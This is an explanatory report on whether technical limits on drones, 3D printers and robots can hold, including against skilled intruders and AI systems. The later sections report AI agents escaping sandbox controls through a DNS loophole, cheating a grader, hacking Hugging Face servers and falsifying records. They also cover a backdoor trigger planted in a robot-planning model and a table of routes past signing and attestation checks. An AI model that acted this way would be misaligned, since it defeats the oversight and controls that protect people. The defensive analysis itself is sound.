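From about 2013, DJI built maps of airports and other sensitive places into its drones' software, a method called geofencing. The drone compared its satellite position with the map, and would not take off in the most restricted zones or fly into them. Pilots with permission to fly in a zone, such as fire crews, could ask DJI to unlock it.

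DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones, so its decision to enforce zones covered much of the market, though no American law required them. In January 2025 DJI replaced its enforced zones in the United States with official airspace data and warnings that the pilot can dismiss, having already made a similar change in much of Europe. It argued that the operator should be responsible for obeying the rules. DJI could remove the zones from drones already in use through the same connection it had used to add them.

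Geofencing never stopped determined users. Hobbyists and small companies offered altered software that removed the limits, and Russian volunteers developed their own for DJI drones used in the war in Ukraine. Anyone who builds a drone from parts can leave out the map of restricted zones. The zones probably worked best against careless owners who did not know they lived near an airport.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead requires most drones that need registration to broadcast an identity number, their position and their controller's position, under its Remote ID rule. They broadcast over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the message, but only the authorities can link the number to an owner. The FAA delayed penalties by six months, until March 2024, partly because owners of older drones could not get the add-on transmitters they needed.

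Makers build the transmitter into new models, so most buyers comply without doing anything. Measuring compliance is harder, because receivers cannot detect drones that are not transmitting, and police would need radar or cameras to count them. The American listing of foreign-made drones does not help with this, because it does not govern how owners fly them.

### Printers that would refuse to make guns

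Neither New York nor California yet requires 3D printers to block the printing of guns, although news reports in 2026 described both states as forcing printer makers to do so. New York passed its law in May (New York State Senate, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers*, 2026). A working group has a year to recommend standards, and officials then have nine months to turn them into rules. The ban on selling printers without blocking technology starts a year after that. If the working group decides the technology is not feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group changes its mind.

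A gun-industry company that broke the sales ban would owe $5,000 for each printer, according to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences could still buy an unblocked printer if the attorney general approved the purchase.

On 26 September 2026, California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047, which aims to block 3D printers from making guns. The law depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which the state's Department of Justice must start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If a standard exists and shows that the technology is feasible, the department has two years to issue requirements, and the sales ban follows a year later. The ban could therefore start as late as mid-2032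 if the department finds a standard at the last moment, in mid-2029. If ASTM has published nothing by mid-2029, the department can stop checking, and *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) points out that the ban may never take effect.

Other states have concentrated on people rather than printers. Colorado's new law punishes people who knowingly print working guns or gun parts, according to Thubron's *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*. News From The States' *More states restrict 3D printed firearms* counts six states that tightened their laws on printed or untraceable guns in 2026, before California acted.

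To make a part on a 3D printer, a designer draws it on a computer and saves its surface as a mesh of triangles. A program called a slicer cuts the shape into thin layers and turns each layer into movements of the print head. The printer receives these instructions without a label identifying the object as a gun. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of a simple rectangular part that became 173,490 lines of instructions. Checking the original shape is therefore much easier than checking the instructions that reach the printer.

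One way to check is to compare the shape's dimensions and structure with a library of known gun parts and refuse anything too similar. Lieb (2026) reports in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* that Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells this kind of search, said it was ready for the job. The other way is to train a program to recognise gun parts in general, including new ones. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* explains that people could get past the library by resizing a design or dividing it into pieces, while a trained program could mistake ordinary tubes, brackets and levers for gun parts.

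Both kinds of error arise because harmless parts and weapon parts can have similar shapes. A gun barrel is a tube, and an S-shaped wall hook can resemble a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) argues that what matters is the intent behind a part, which its geometry does not reveal.

Even with an accurate detector, most blocked jobs would be harmless, because gun parts are rare. Lieb cites an industry estimate of over 3 million 3D printers worldwide. Suppose each does one job a week, and one job in 100,000 is a gun part. If the detector catches 90% of gun parts and wrongly blocks one harmless job in 1,000, it will stop 27 gun parts a week, miss three, and refuse about 3,000 harmless jobs. Users whose harmless jobs keep being refused have a reason to look for a way round the detector that photocopier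 users don't have.

Nobody has yet had to comply, so there is no evidence on how well blocking works. *AB 2047* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, says committee staff could not find any performance standards for such detectors. Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' measures but told Lieb that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere.

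### The open-source objection

Many 3D printers run open-source firmware such as Marlin or Klipper, which anyone can change, so an owner could install a version without the detector. People can also build a whole printer from common motors and rails. To ensure the detector stays in place, a maker would have to sell printers that accept only its own software.

EFF objected in April 2026 that California's bill would make it a crime to disable the detector, which would in effect outlaw independent firmware. The Senate committee thought hobbyists were unlikely to break the law by accident, because the offence required intent to make guns. Legislators dropped the offence from the final version, along with compulsory declarations for each model and a public list of approved printers. The final law restricts sales, and TechRadar notes that owners of existing printers don't have to change them.

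That answers the complaint about criminal penalties but not a commercial one. Makers could use the requirement as a reason to tie customers to their own software, and EFF says that New York's law will let them do so and collect users' data. Opponents quoted by the Senate committee add that printers lack the computing power to run the detector, so owners would have to send every design to the maker's servers. The need for servers is less certain than they claim, because both laws allow the detector to run in firmware and nobody has written the standard yet. If they are right, a similar rule for robots would conflict with keeping factories offline, since each machine would need a permanent link to its maker to work.

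New York's definition already includes factory machines such as computer-controlled mills, because it covers machines that cut material away as well as those that add it. Its literal wording would also include a robot arm that carves or prints an object from a design file. California's definition covers only printers that build up layers of resin or similar material, but the final bill omits an exemption for industrial printers that earlier versions contained.

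Ordinary rules on sellers and parts may have done more than any detector could. The Senate committee reports that Californian police recovered 23% fewer untraceable guns in 2023 than in 2021, a period when California and the federal government tightened their rules on gun kits and unfinished parts. The timing does not prove that the rules caused the fall, but the rules had the advantage of applying to a limited number of companies that sell recognisable goods.

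### Five conditions, applied to robots

Five conditions help explain why banknote detection lasted and why the other controls have had more trouble. A government can negotiate more easily with a few makers than with hundreds. Closed hardware makes a limit harder to remove, and buyers who don't mind the limit won't try to remove it. The machine must be able to detect the forbidden act. Through continuing contact, the maker can update the limit as the threat changes.

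| Machine | Few makers | Closed hardware | Recognisable forbidden act | Buyers who do not mind | Continuing contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copiers and image software | Mostly | Mostly | Yes: a printed mark | Yes | Hardly needed |
| Advanced machine tools | Mostly | Mostly | Relocation yes, weapons work no | Partly | Partly, through servicing |
| Consumer drones | Yes | Partly | Yes: a place on a map | Partly | Yes |
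| 3D printers | No | No | Poorly | No | Partly |
| General-purpose robots | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Depends on the limit | Usually |

Robots only partly meet the first condition, because a few large companies have long supplied most industrial arms, but China alone has many humanoid makers. A large market can still influence makers elsewhere. The Syracuse Law Review article *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* predicts that New York and California together will be a big enough market to make 3D printer companies change their products everywhere. Robot makers might respond the same way to EU or Chinese rules, though a company that sells only at home could ignore foreign ones.

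Most commercial robots have closed software, but the attacks on Unitree's machines show that closed software can still be hacked. Skilled builders can also make a simple arm or a small humanoid from ordinary motors and published designs. These machines would probably be less capable than commercial ones, which would hinder someone evading a limit on heavy factory work more than someone evading a limit on spying.

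Whether buyers object to a limit depends on what it prevents. Protection against hijackers resembles banknote detection, because owners have no reason to remove it. A cap on production resembles the machine-tool controls, and limits on an owner's software fall in between.

Robots do best on continuing contact with their makers, since most already receive updates. But a maker can also use this contact to remove a limit, as DJI did. If a factory keeps its robots on a separate network, a regulator would have to check that the staff had installed each new limit.

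### Why a robot's act is harder to recognise than a banknote

All the information a copier needs is in the image on its glass, but a robot's act unfolds over time, and its meaning often depends on facts that no sensor can detect. A factory robot fastening a motor into another robot's shoulder might be repairing an old machine, building one that the factory is licensed to make, or building one beyond the legal limit. The movements and camera images could be identical in all three cases, and only the factory's records would differ.

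The same applies outside factories. A robot that carries a box out of a warehouse may be making a delivery or helping a thief. If it hands somebody a kitchen knife, the person may want to chop vegetables or threaten a neighbour. Unlike banknotes, these acts can't be marked so that a machine recognises them. An intruder can also divide a forbidden job among several robots so that none of them does anything unusual, just as a gun designer can divide a part into pieces to avoid detection.

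An AI model that processes video and sound from the room has more information for judging a request than a program that matches shapes. It might detect that the person asking for the knife is shouting. But attackers can also mislead the model, as the jailbreaking experiments show, and a wrong refusal can do more harm than wasting a print job. A care robot that misread the scene and stopped halfway through lifting a patient could injure them.

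Regulators would do better to choose limits that a machine can measure. A robot can check its own speed and force and compare its position with a map, as DJI's drones did. A relocation lock could suit a welding arm bolted to a factory floor. A humanoid moves all day, so it would need a boundary around the site instead, but satellite signals are often too weak indoors to track its position. The site could use fixed radio beacons, but an intruder might move or imitate them.

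The banknote method could also work in places that somebody controls. A hospital could put a standard machine-readable mark on the door of its medicine store, and regulators could require every robot sold for public buildings to stop when its camera detects the mark. This would prevent mistakes and casual misuse at little cost, but anyone in the corridor could defeat it by covering the mark with tape.

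## Would the limits hold against a skilled intruder or an AI system?

A limit that can be defeated with a strip of tape can still prevent accidents. A capable attacker is harder to stop, because they can study a control for months and target its weakest part. In 2026 AI systems began to do this kind of work with little human help, though the known targets were websites and servers.

### What AI intruders did in 2026

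The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated networks. One exercise imitates a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a person about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, made by the AI company Anthropic, was the first model to complete the exercise, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed another exercise, Cooling Tower, which ends in an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck among the office computers before reaching that equipment.

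AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished the company attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, so that exercise is more like an attack on a robot cell than the company attack is.

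The simulated networks were small and undefended, and nobody was watching for intruders. The model started with access to the networks and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Many robots are poorly defended. On 2 December, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON published a database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Only 127 of its 255 robot-specific entries had a confirmed fix, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Attackers could exploit 167 of the 255 over a network without logging in.

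AI hacking ability is also growing quickly. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks would take a person. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown roughly sixfold each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. The exact rate is uncertain because AISI has only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

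On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

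The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on a separate evaluation and reached a more cautious conclusion. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved none in the hardest group and did not break into any fully hardened target. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". The disagreement matters less for robots than for banks, because a robot with a shared factory password falls far short of either standard.

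OpenAI restricts access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. In its own tests, the model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. Such restrictions don't bind anyone who runs an open-weight model, which people can download and use without the maker's supervision. In 2025 these models were six to ten months behind the best commercial ones at hacking, and AISI has since found a smaller gap. AISI warns that open-weight models may take longer to match the latest jump in ability.

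Criminals have started using AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In November Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had set up agents to find flaws and write code to exploit them without human help. They attacked French media, entertainment and education websites in what was probably the first fully automated cyberattack, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026).

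OpenAI agents, not criminals, carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* reports that about 700 agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. They were taking a hacking test and looked for ways to cheat the automated grader. They got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

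As of early December 2026, no publicly known incident had involved an AI system seizing robots. The incidents on Big Technology's list all involved websites, servers and online services, including Australia's public health insurance system. In November the US homeland security secretary suggested that superintelligence might be behind failures at Microsoft, an aviation regulator and a bank, but investigators traced them to ordinary technical faults.

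Even so, an intruder who can break into a server may need few new skills to reach a robot. Servers send fleets their commands, and the DJI case showed that one badly protected server can expose thousands of machines.

### Ways past the controls

The table sets out five broad routes that an intruder could take.

| Route | Controls it can defeat | What the intruder needs | What can limit the damage |
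|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a signing key | Secure boot and signed updates | Access to the maker's keys, or to someone who uses them | Several keys held by different organisations |
| Corrupt an update before the maker signs it | Secure boot, attestation and separate networks | Access to the systems of the maker or one of its suppliers | Independent tests, and trials on a few robots |
| Recruit or deceive a worker | Air gaps, on-site control and human approval | One person with a key, a pass or a password | Two people for every critical job |
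| Alter the counting records | Licences and limits on growth | Access to the owner's or regulator's database | Physical counts and independent records |
| Attack the checker | Firewalls, attestation and random inspections | Access to the computer that does the checking | A second checker from another supplier |

Limits on connections often fail because of an overlooked exception. Big Technology reported that in September an OpenAI research agent escaped its restricted internet environment through a loophole in DNS, the service that turns internet names into numerical addresses. A factory's firewall could have the same weakness if it blocked every unapproved website but let robots send any DNS request.

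Security updates now create a risk because comparing a program before and after an update reveals which flaw the maker has just fixed. The agents that Google described made this comparison for each update. Every robot is then an easier target until it receives the update, so a warehouse should shorten its usual trial of updates when a fix is urgent.

A one-way link resists this kind of attack better, because the intruder would need someone to lay another cable or carry something inside. Stuxnet entered Natanz through contractors who did not know they were helping. An AI system could also look for helpers by email or telephone, and might offer them money or pretend to be a manager.

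There is some evidence that AI agents will act against people without being told to. During one of its own evaluations, AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, some of them attacks on real people and organisations, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI knew of no real-world harm. Persuading a technician to open a locked cabinet would be a different task, but a factory can prepare for it by requiring a second person to confirm the job with a known colleague.

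Software checks fail if an intruder corrupts a robot's AI model before it is signed, because attestation would then report the corrupted model as approved. In October 2026 researchers at Binghamton University described planting a hidden trigger in the language model that planned a robot's work. When a request to cut an apple contained the trigger, the robot instead used a plastic knife on a replica of a human hand. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* notes that the danger is greatest when a robot relies on another company's model.

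The same researchers built a second AI system that reviews each step of a plan in light of the earlier ones. One of the researchers described the system as "reasonably accurate" at spotting harmful plans. It would help against a crude trigger, but an intruder who controlled the robot's computer could switch the system off if it ran on that computer.

The chip these checks rely on can also have flaws. According to Modern Robotics, Anthropic's models recently found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for security chips, and Caliptra's developers have fixed it. AI helped defenders here because they looked for the flaw before attackers did. But if a flaw is in the circuits of chips already inside robots, the maker has to replace the chips.

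Signature checks also depend on sound cryptography. In December 2026 the NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. It did not yet see an immediate and widespread threat, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that they had found weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that both companies plan to move their systems to newer methods by the first half of 2027.

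The companies are withholding details, so outsiders cannot tell whether signatures on robot software are at risk. The Times of Israel's *‘Do not underestimate’* (2026) notes that cryptography proves identity as well as keeping secrets, and signed updates depend on that proof. American and British officials want organisations to finish switching to the new methods by the start of 2031. A factory arm bought today could still be working then, with an old public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. Regulators could require new robots to support the new methods.

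Production limits depend on records, which an intruder or a dishonest owner can change. The agents in the July incident deleted or altered records of their actions, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели сговаривались устроить побег и заметали за собой следы* (2026). An independent investigation found that one agent in five showed a clear interest in falsifying evidence. A regulator should not rely on production figures from a factory's own AI system when that system would benefit from a lower count.

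People can count robots without trusting any software. But if a computer chooses which sites inspectors visit, an intruder could steer them away from sites where extra robots are hidden. Officials can avoid this by drawing numbered balls to choose the sites on the morning of the inspection. If they also compare the count with other organisations' records, an intruder would have to alter all those records consistently.

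### RAND's warning

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, from the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could be one software update away from control by a hostile AI system or by people using one. They count self-driving cars, drones and household machines as robots. Their worst cases assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They accept that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive.

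They treat each hijacked robot as an insider already at work in a home, street or factory. Their threat table sorts possible harm by attacker and severity. In the version below, "joint" means people, AI systems and robots acting together.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | A joint insurgency | Joint general warfare |
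| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opposing groups | A series of assaults | A joint terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Individuals | Stalking people and their families, or extorting money | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

Vermeer and colleagues imagine a catastrophic, coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which some machines damage fuel stores while others block the roads and railways. The attack disrupts a third of American container shipping capacity, and repairs take longer because robots have replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

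This is a scenario, and Vermeer and colleagues did not test whether anyone could carry it out. The claim about one software update is sound for a single fleet, and Shark's robot vacuums show how large a fleet can be. Modern Robotics reports that someone with a certificate taken from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. In 24 hours, the researcher saw about 674,000 serial numbers of vacuums whose replies suggested that they had the command feature. He took control of only one other vacuum, which he had bought himself. SharkNinja fixed the flaw in July 2026.

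However, vacuum cleaners cannot lift anything or open a door. Humanoids can, but there are still few of them, and an attacker would have to compromise several companies to reach most of them, unless the companies used the same vulnerable component or cloud service. The catastrophic column describes what might happen in the future more than what could happen now.

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies as a pyramid. At the base, engineers design robots to be safe from the start, so that a failing machine moves somewhere it can wait without hurting anyone. The middle layer is security rules against hacking and physical tampering. The top layer is laws and incentives, including liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and bans. For most uses, they expect existing good practice to control the risks if companies apply it properly.

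They say regulators of mobile robots could, for example, require software updates to arrive by cable at authorised charging stations, limit speed and grip strength, and forbid wireless signals except from authorised controllers. Regulators could also require receivers that signal a robot to keep away from a dangerous site or shut down safely.

Some of these ideas would create new targets. If every charging station downloaded updates from the same server, an intruder on that server could still reach the whole fleet. A shutdown receiver is useful against a hijacker, but anyone who could forge the shutdown signal could stop every ambulance robot in a city. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that implementing their examples would involve trade-offs.

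Their most useful advice is to prefer specialised machines. Makers should include only the movement, sensors and computing power that the job needs, and regulators should ask them to justify anything more. A hacked floor cleaner can spy on a family but cannot use tools because it has no hands. They would allow simple cleaning robots in most homes and offices with few rules, but bar them from places such as military command centres.

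They worry most about robots that combine high mobility, skilled hands and an onboard computer powerful enough to run AGI. They suggest banning such robots from some sensitive places or regulating them carefully, and would ban armed ones everywhere for civilian use. They also suggest banning fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits cannot justify the risk.

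If a general-purpose robot such as a humanoid has an onboard computer too limited to plan its own movements, it has to receive instructions over a network, which gives an intruder another way in. Removing the radio means the robot needs more computing power on board. A specialised robot can avoid this trade-off if its job is simple enough to need neither a large model nor a permanent connection.

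Vermeer and colleagues admit that "few—if any" broad restrictions would not jeopardise economic competitiveness. The abilities that would help an attacker also let a robot replace a sick worker or care for an elderly person. The researchers expect enforcement to be difficult too, because makers could follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and there might be too many machines to inspect. Experts also have no agreed test for AGI, which would complicate a ban on using it in robot controllers.

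### Are robots easier to control than software?

An AI model can copy itself, or a thief can copy it, in the time it takes to transfer a file, but building a robot takes motors, magnets and a factory, and running it takes electricity. Inspectors can also see robots, count them and remove their batteries. So even if safeguards on AI software failed, a hostile AI system would still lack the means to act without people if the government had kept the number of capable robots low.

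This argument has good support. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a laboratory to study the safety of physical AI, observe that digital AI affects the physical world only through people's actions. Perlo and colleagues note that developers are only slowly combining new AI models with robots advanced enough to use them. Commercial models' lead over open-weight ones is also shrinking, which suggests that a limit on software may last only months, while building a factory can take years.

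However, an AI system does not need a robot if it can persuade, pay or threaten people. They could build or repair machines for it, or carry out an attack. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers through phones before robots can replace them. Relying on people is still a real obstacle for the AI system, because they can refuse, make mistakes or call the police.

An attacker could also use robots that people have already bought. Slow manufacturing offers no protection against this, because the robots already exist. A robot could work normally for years and become dangerous after one software update. An inspector cannot tell who controls a robot by looking at it.

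An AI system with hostile aims might behave well until robots were common. Each year the robots proved useful would give owners more reason to buy them and governments more reason to relax the rules. This scenario assumes that the system hides its aims for a long time, which nobody has shown in a robot. But people would grow more dependent on robots even without a hostile plan, which would make withdrawing them later more expensive.

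Being able to see robots does not guarantee that they can be shut down quickly either. Alt and colleagues point out that somebody may have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes to disable a fleet. If each technician could reach and disable 24 robots a day, a thousand technicians would need about six weeks to disable a million. Owners could disable them much faster if each robot had a switch that they could reach safely.

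The argument is therefore a good reason to watch robot factories early, while their output is small, but it is much less reassuring about hijacking once large fleets are in use.

### Defences that still work when the software is hostile

If an intruder controlled every program in the robot, its fleet server and the maker's update service, only defences that rely on wires, weight, distance or people could still work.

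An emergency stop can withstand a skilled intruder or an AI system only if the button cuts power to the motors directly. Many stops rely partly on software. Armed forces use the Vision 60, a robot dog made by Ghost Robotics. Spain's cybersecurity institute reported that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could operate its emergency stop without a password. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network lock out the real operator. Modern Robotics reported in December that neither flaw had a known fix.

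A wired stop button for a factory arm can sit outside the fence, where workers can press it safely. It is harder to place on a humanoid, because a button on the robot's back is little use to somebody it is moving towards. Brakes that lock the joints when power fails would make a fall less likely, though a robot stopped mid-step might still topple.

Limits on force work best when they come from the machinery. An intruder can erase a speed limit in software but cannot make a small motor as strong as a large one. The energy of a moving robot is

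E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v is its speed. A 70-kilogram humanoid has 35 joules at one metre per second and 315 joules at three, so gearing that keeps it to the lower speed cuts the energy of a collision by eight-ninths. It does nothing about a fall. If the robot's centre of mass drops 80 centimetres, gravity releases about 550 joules, so low weight matters as well as low speed.

Weak robots can still do harm by opening a valve or unlocking a door. Physical separation protects better against this. A site can keep robots away from dangerous controls with a locked door that only a person can open, provided that the lock is not on the robots' network.

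Batteries set another limit that software cannot extend. If a fleet's robots run for at most four hours on a charge, cutting power to the chargers will stop them all within four hours, without anyone having to approach them. The switch has to be manual, and staff must lock away spare batteries in case the robots can change their own. This method is far too slow to stop an assault, but it could prevent a hijacker from holding a building for days.

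Robots with good hands could remove some of these safeguards. Alt and colleagues warn that a machine with access to its own hardware might remove its guardrails, and a hijacked robot could do the same to another robot. Makers can put brakes and power limiters inside sealed joints that need special tools to open, and owners can keep those tools away from the robots. People would still need to inspect the seals, since a compromised robot could falsely report that they were intact.

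Buying from several suppliers limits how many machines one bad update can affect, but it makes smaller incidents more common. Suppose a hospital has 60 robots, 20 from each of three makers, and each maker has an independent 5% chance of a serious compromise in a year. With one supplier, the hospital would have a 5% chance of losing all 60. With three, the chance of losing all 60 falls to about 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least 20 rises to about 14%. Using several suppliers also requires more spare parts and training, and the protection fails if all three makers use the same AI model or cloud service.

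Manual fallback means keeping enough people, tools and written instructions to do the essential work without robots. Alt and colleagues warn that people lose the practical knowledge to perform or repair a process once machines take it over, and buildings designed around robots may be hard for people to work in. A hospital whose robots deliver medicines could run one shift a month without them, which is about 1% of its working time if it has three shifts a day. Managers would find out whether enough staff still knew the routes and could open the medicine store by hand.

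## Would states accept such limits, and could they check one another?

A government that makes its own robots can get more without hacking anyone else's, by ordering its factories to build them. It can also tell its inspectors to stay away and deny everything to other countries. A limit on robots would hold between countries only if each government wanted it and could tell whether the others were complying.

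### Two countries and one limit

Suppose countries A and B each have 100,000 capable robots and agree not to increase their number by more than 12% a year. If both comply, each has about 200,000 after six years. If B secretly doubles its robots every year, it has 6.4 million by then, more than 30 times as many as A.

Both governments would rather both accept the limit than pay for a race, but each fears being the only one that complies. The table gives A's score for each outcome, and B faces the same choice.

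| | B keeps the limit | B builds freely |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 4 | 0 |
| A builds freely | 3 | 2 |

Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will comply. A's average score is 4p if it keeps the limit and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it builds freely. Keeping the limit is better only if p is above two-thirds. If A's estimate were 60%, it would start building, even though a race leaves both countries worse off than shared restraint.

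Inspections could make A more confident and warn it earlier. If A discovered the cheating after one year, B would have 200,000 robots to A's 112,000, and A could still catch up. If the score for that outcome rises from 0 to 1, the confidence A needs falls to one-half.

The agreement breaks down if a government would rather be the only one to build than have both sides keep to the limit. If building alone scored 5, A would do better by building, whether or not B did. Inspections would then help only if they led to a penalty big enough to cancel the gain.

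Some researchers think the gains could be that large. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson considers whether the leader in AI could come to dominate through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* introduces an interview with Damon Binder, who estimates that an economy with free labour could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. If so, a country with strict rules could still grow fast enough to alarm its neighbours. Binder also discusses why competition makes restraint unstable.

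President Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. A government that believed the same about robots would have little reason to accept a shared limit.

### Would authoritarian states grow faster?

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss another reason for distrust between states. They suggest that authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in rapid industrial growth, and could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. One plausible reason is that such regimes can hold down consumption, while voters in democracies would probably object to going without new cars and houses so that factories could build more factories.

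A reader of the interview doubts that AI could replace markets so easily. An AI planner could learn how much wood and work go into a chair, but without market prices it would find it much harder to work out how badly people want the chair, or what pay would persuade them to dig trenches. The reader accepts that the problem would shrink if one unified system ran everything. The objection applies best to an economy that serves consumers, since a regime that wanted only robots could ignore much of what its people preferred.

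The war in Ukraine is better evidence against the claim. Ukraine has an elected government, although it rules under martial law and receives a lot of foreign money. It says the country makes about 10 million drones a year. Ukrainian forecasters expect Russia, which has a much larger economy, to use roughly that many in 2026. Fear of defeat seems to matter at least as much as the type of government.

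### What governments build under threat

Most of these machines are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that President Zelensky wants to double output from 10 million drones a year to 20 million. People doubted him when he first promised 1 million. *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to make 8–9 million FPV drones in 2026. He says the country makes even more bomber and interceptor drones, which would put the total well above the president's 10 million.

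Ukraine's drone purchases show how fast the build-up has been. In October, the country's defence ministry said its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many (The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026)). At that rate, deliveries double in a little over six months. Production may have grown more slowly, because the ministry could also have bought a larger share of the drones produced.

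This is faster than the one-year doubling that Forethought expects from robot factories at first, and Ukraine did it with human workers. But these drones are simple, and Ukraine could use imported parts and existing workshops. People approved each expansion, so a rule requiring human approval would not have slowed the growth.

Russia is expanding too. It has ordered more than 100,000 drones for 2026, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026). *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026) reports Zelensky's account of internal Russian documents that set out spending plans for 2027. Both claims come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and wants more air-defence weapons from its allies.

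China does not publish its military drone output, but it supplies most of the parts in Russia's new Geran-5 attack drone. The US Drone Dominance programme has ordered another 1,320 attack drones from a Ukrainian company, and Frudd reports that the Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

Peacetime policy also suggests that states would be reluctant to accept limits. In March 2025 China announced a state-backed fund that it expects to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for technologies such as AI and robotics. The United States asks foreign robot makers to promise to build new factories there. Governments also exempt themselves from their own rules. The FCC listing does not restrict federal purchases, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to products developed exclusively for defence or national security. A treaty with the same exemptions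 would not cover the robots that rival governments fear most.

### What rivals could see from outside

Suppose B hides a humanoid production line in a plant that makes cars or washing machines. Satellites can measure the roof and spot new halls, but B could change what it makes inside existing large halls without changing the plant's outline. Tesla announced in January 2026 that it would stop making two car models in Fremont, California, and use the space to build humanoids, but a government that wanted to hide such a change would not announce it.

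The drone plant at Alabuga, in the Russian region of Tatarstan, shows how much outsiders can learn about a closely watched factory. In LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026), a satellite-image analyst said that builders were working around the clock on new halls, but he could not say when the halls would open. Floor area also does not translate directly into output. In Fakti.bg's *Expert forecasts how many Russian attack drones will target Ukraine in 2027*, the aviation expert Valeriy Romanenko estimates that Russia could make 5,000–6,000 jet-powered drones a month in 2027, and that doubling the production facilities would raise this only to 8,000–9,000 because staff and parts also limit output.

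Power use is another clue, since a new factory needs a larger grid connection and infrared satellites can detect its heat. But a car plant's paint shop and ovens use so much energy that the extra demand from a robot assembly line could fall within the plant's normal variation. An appliance maker that started building robots could keep its electricity use steady by making fewer washing machines.

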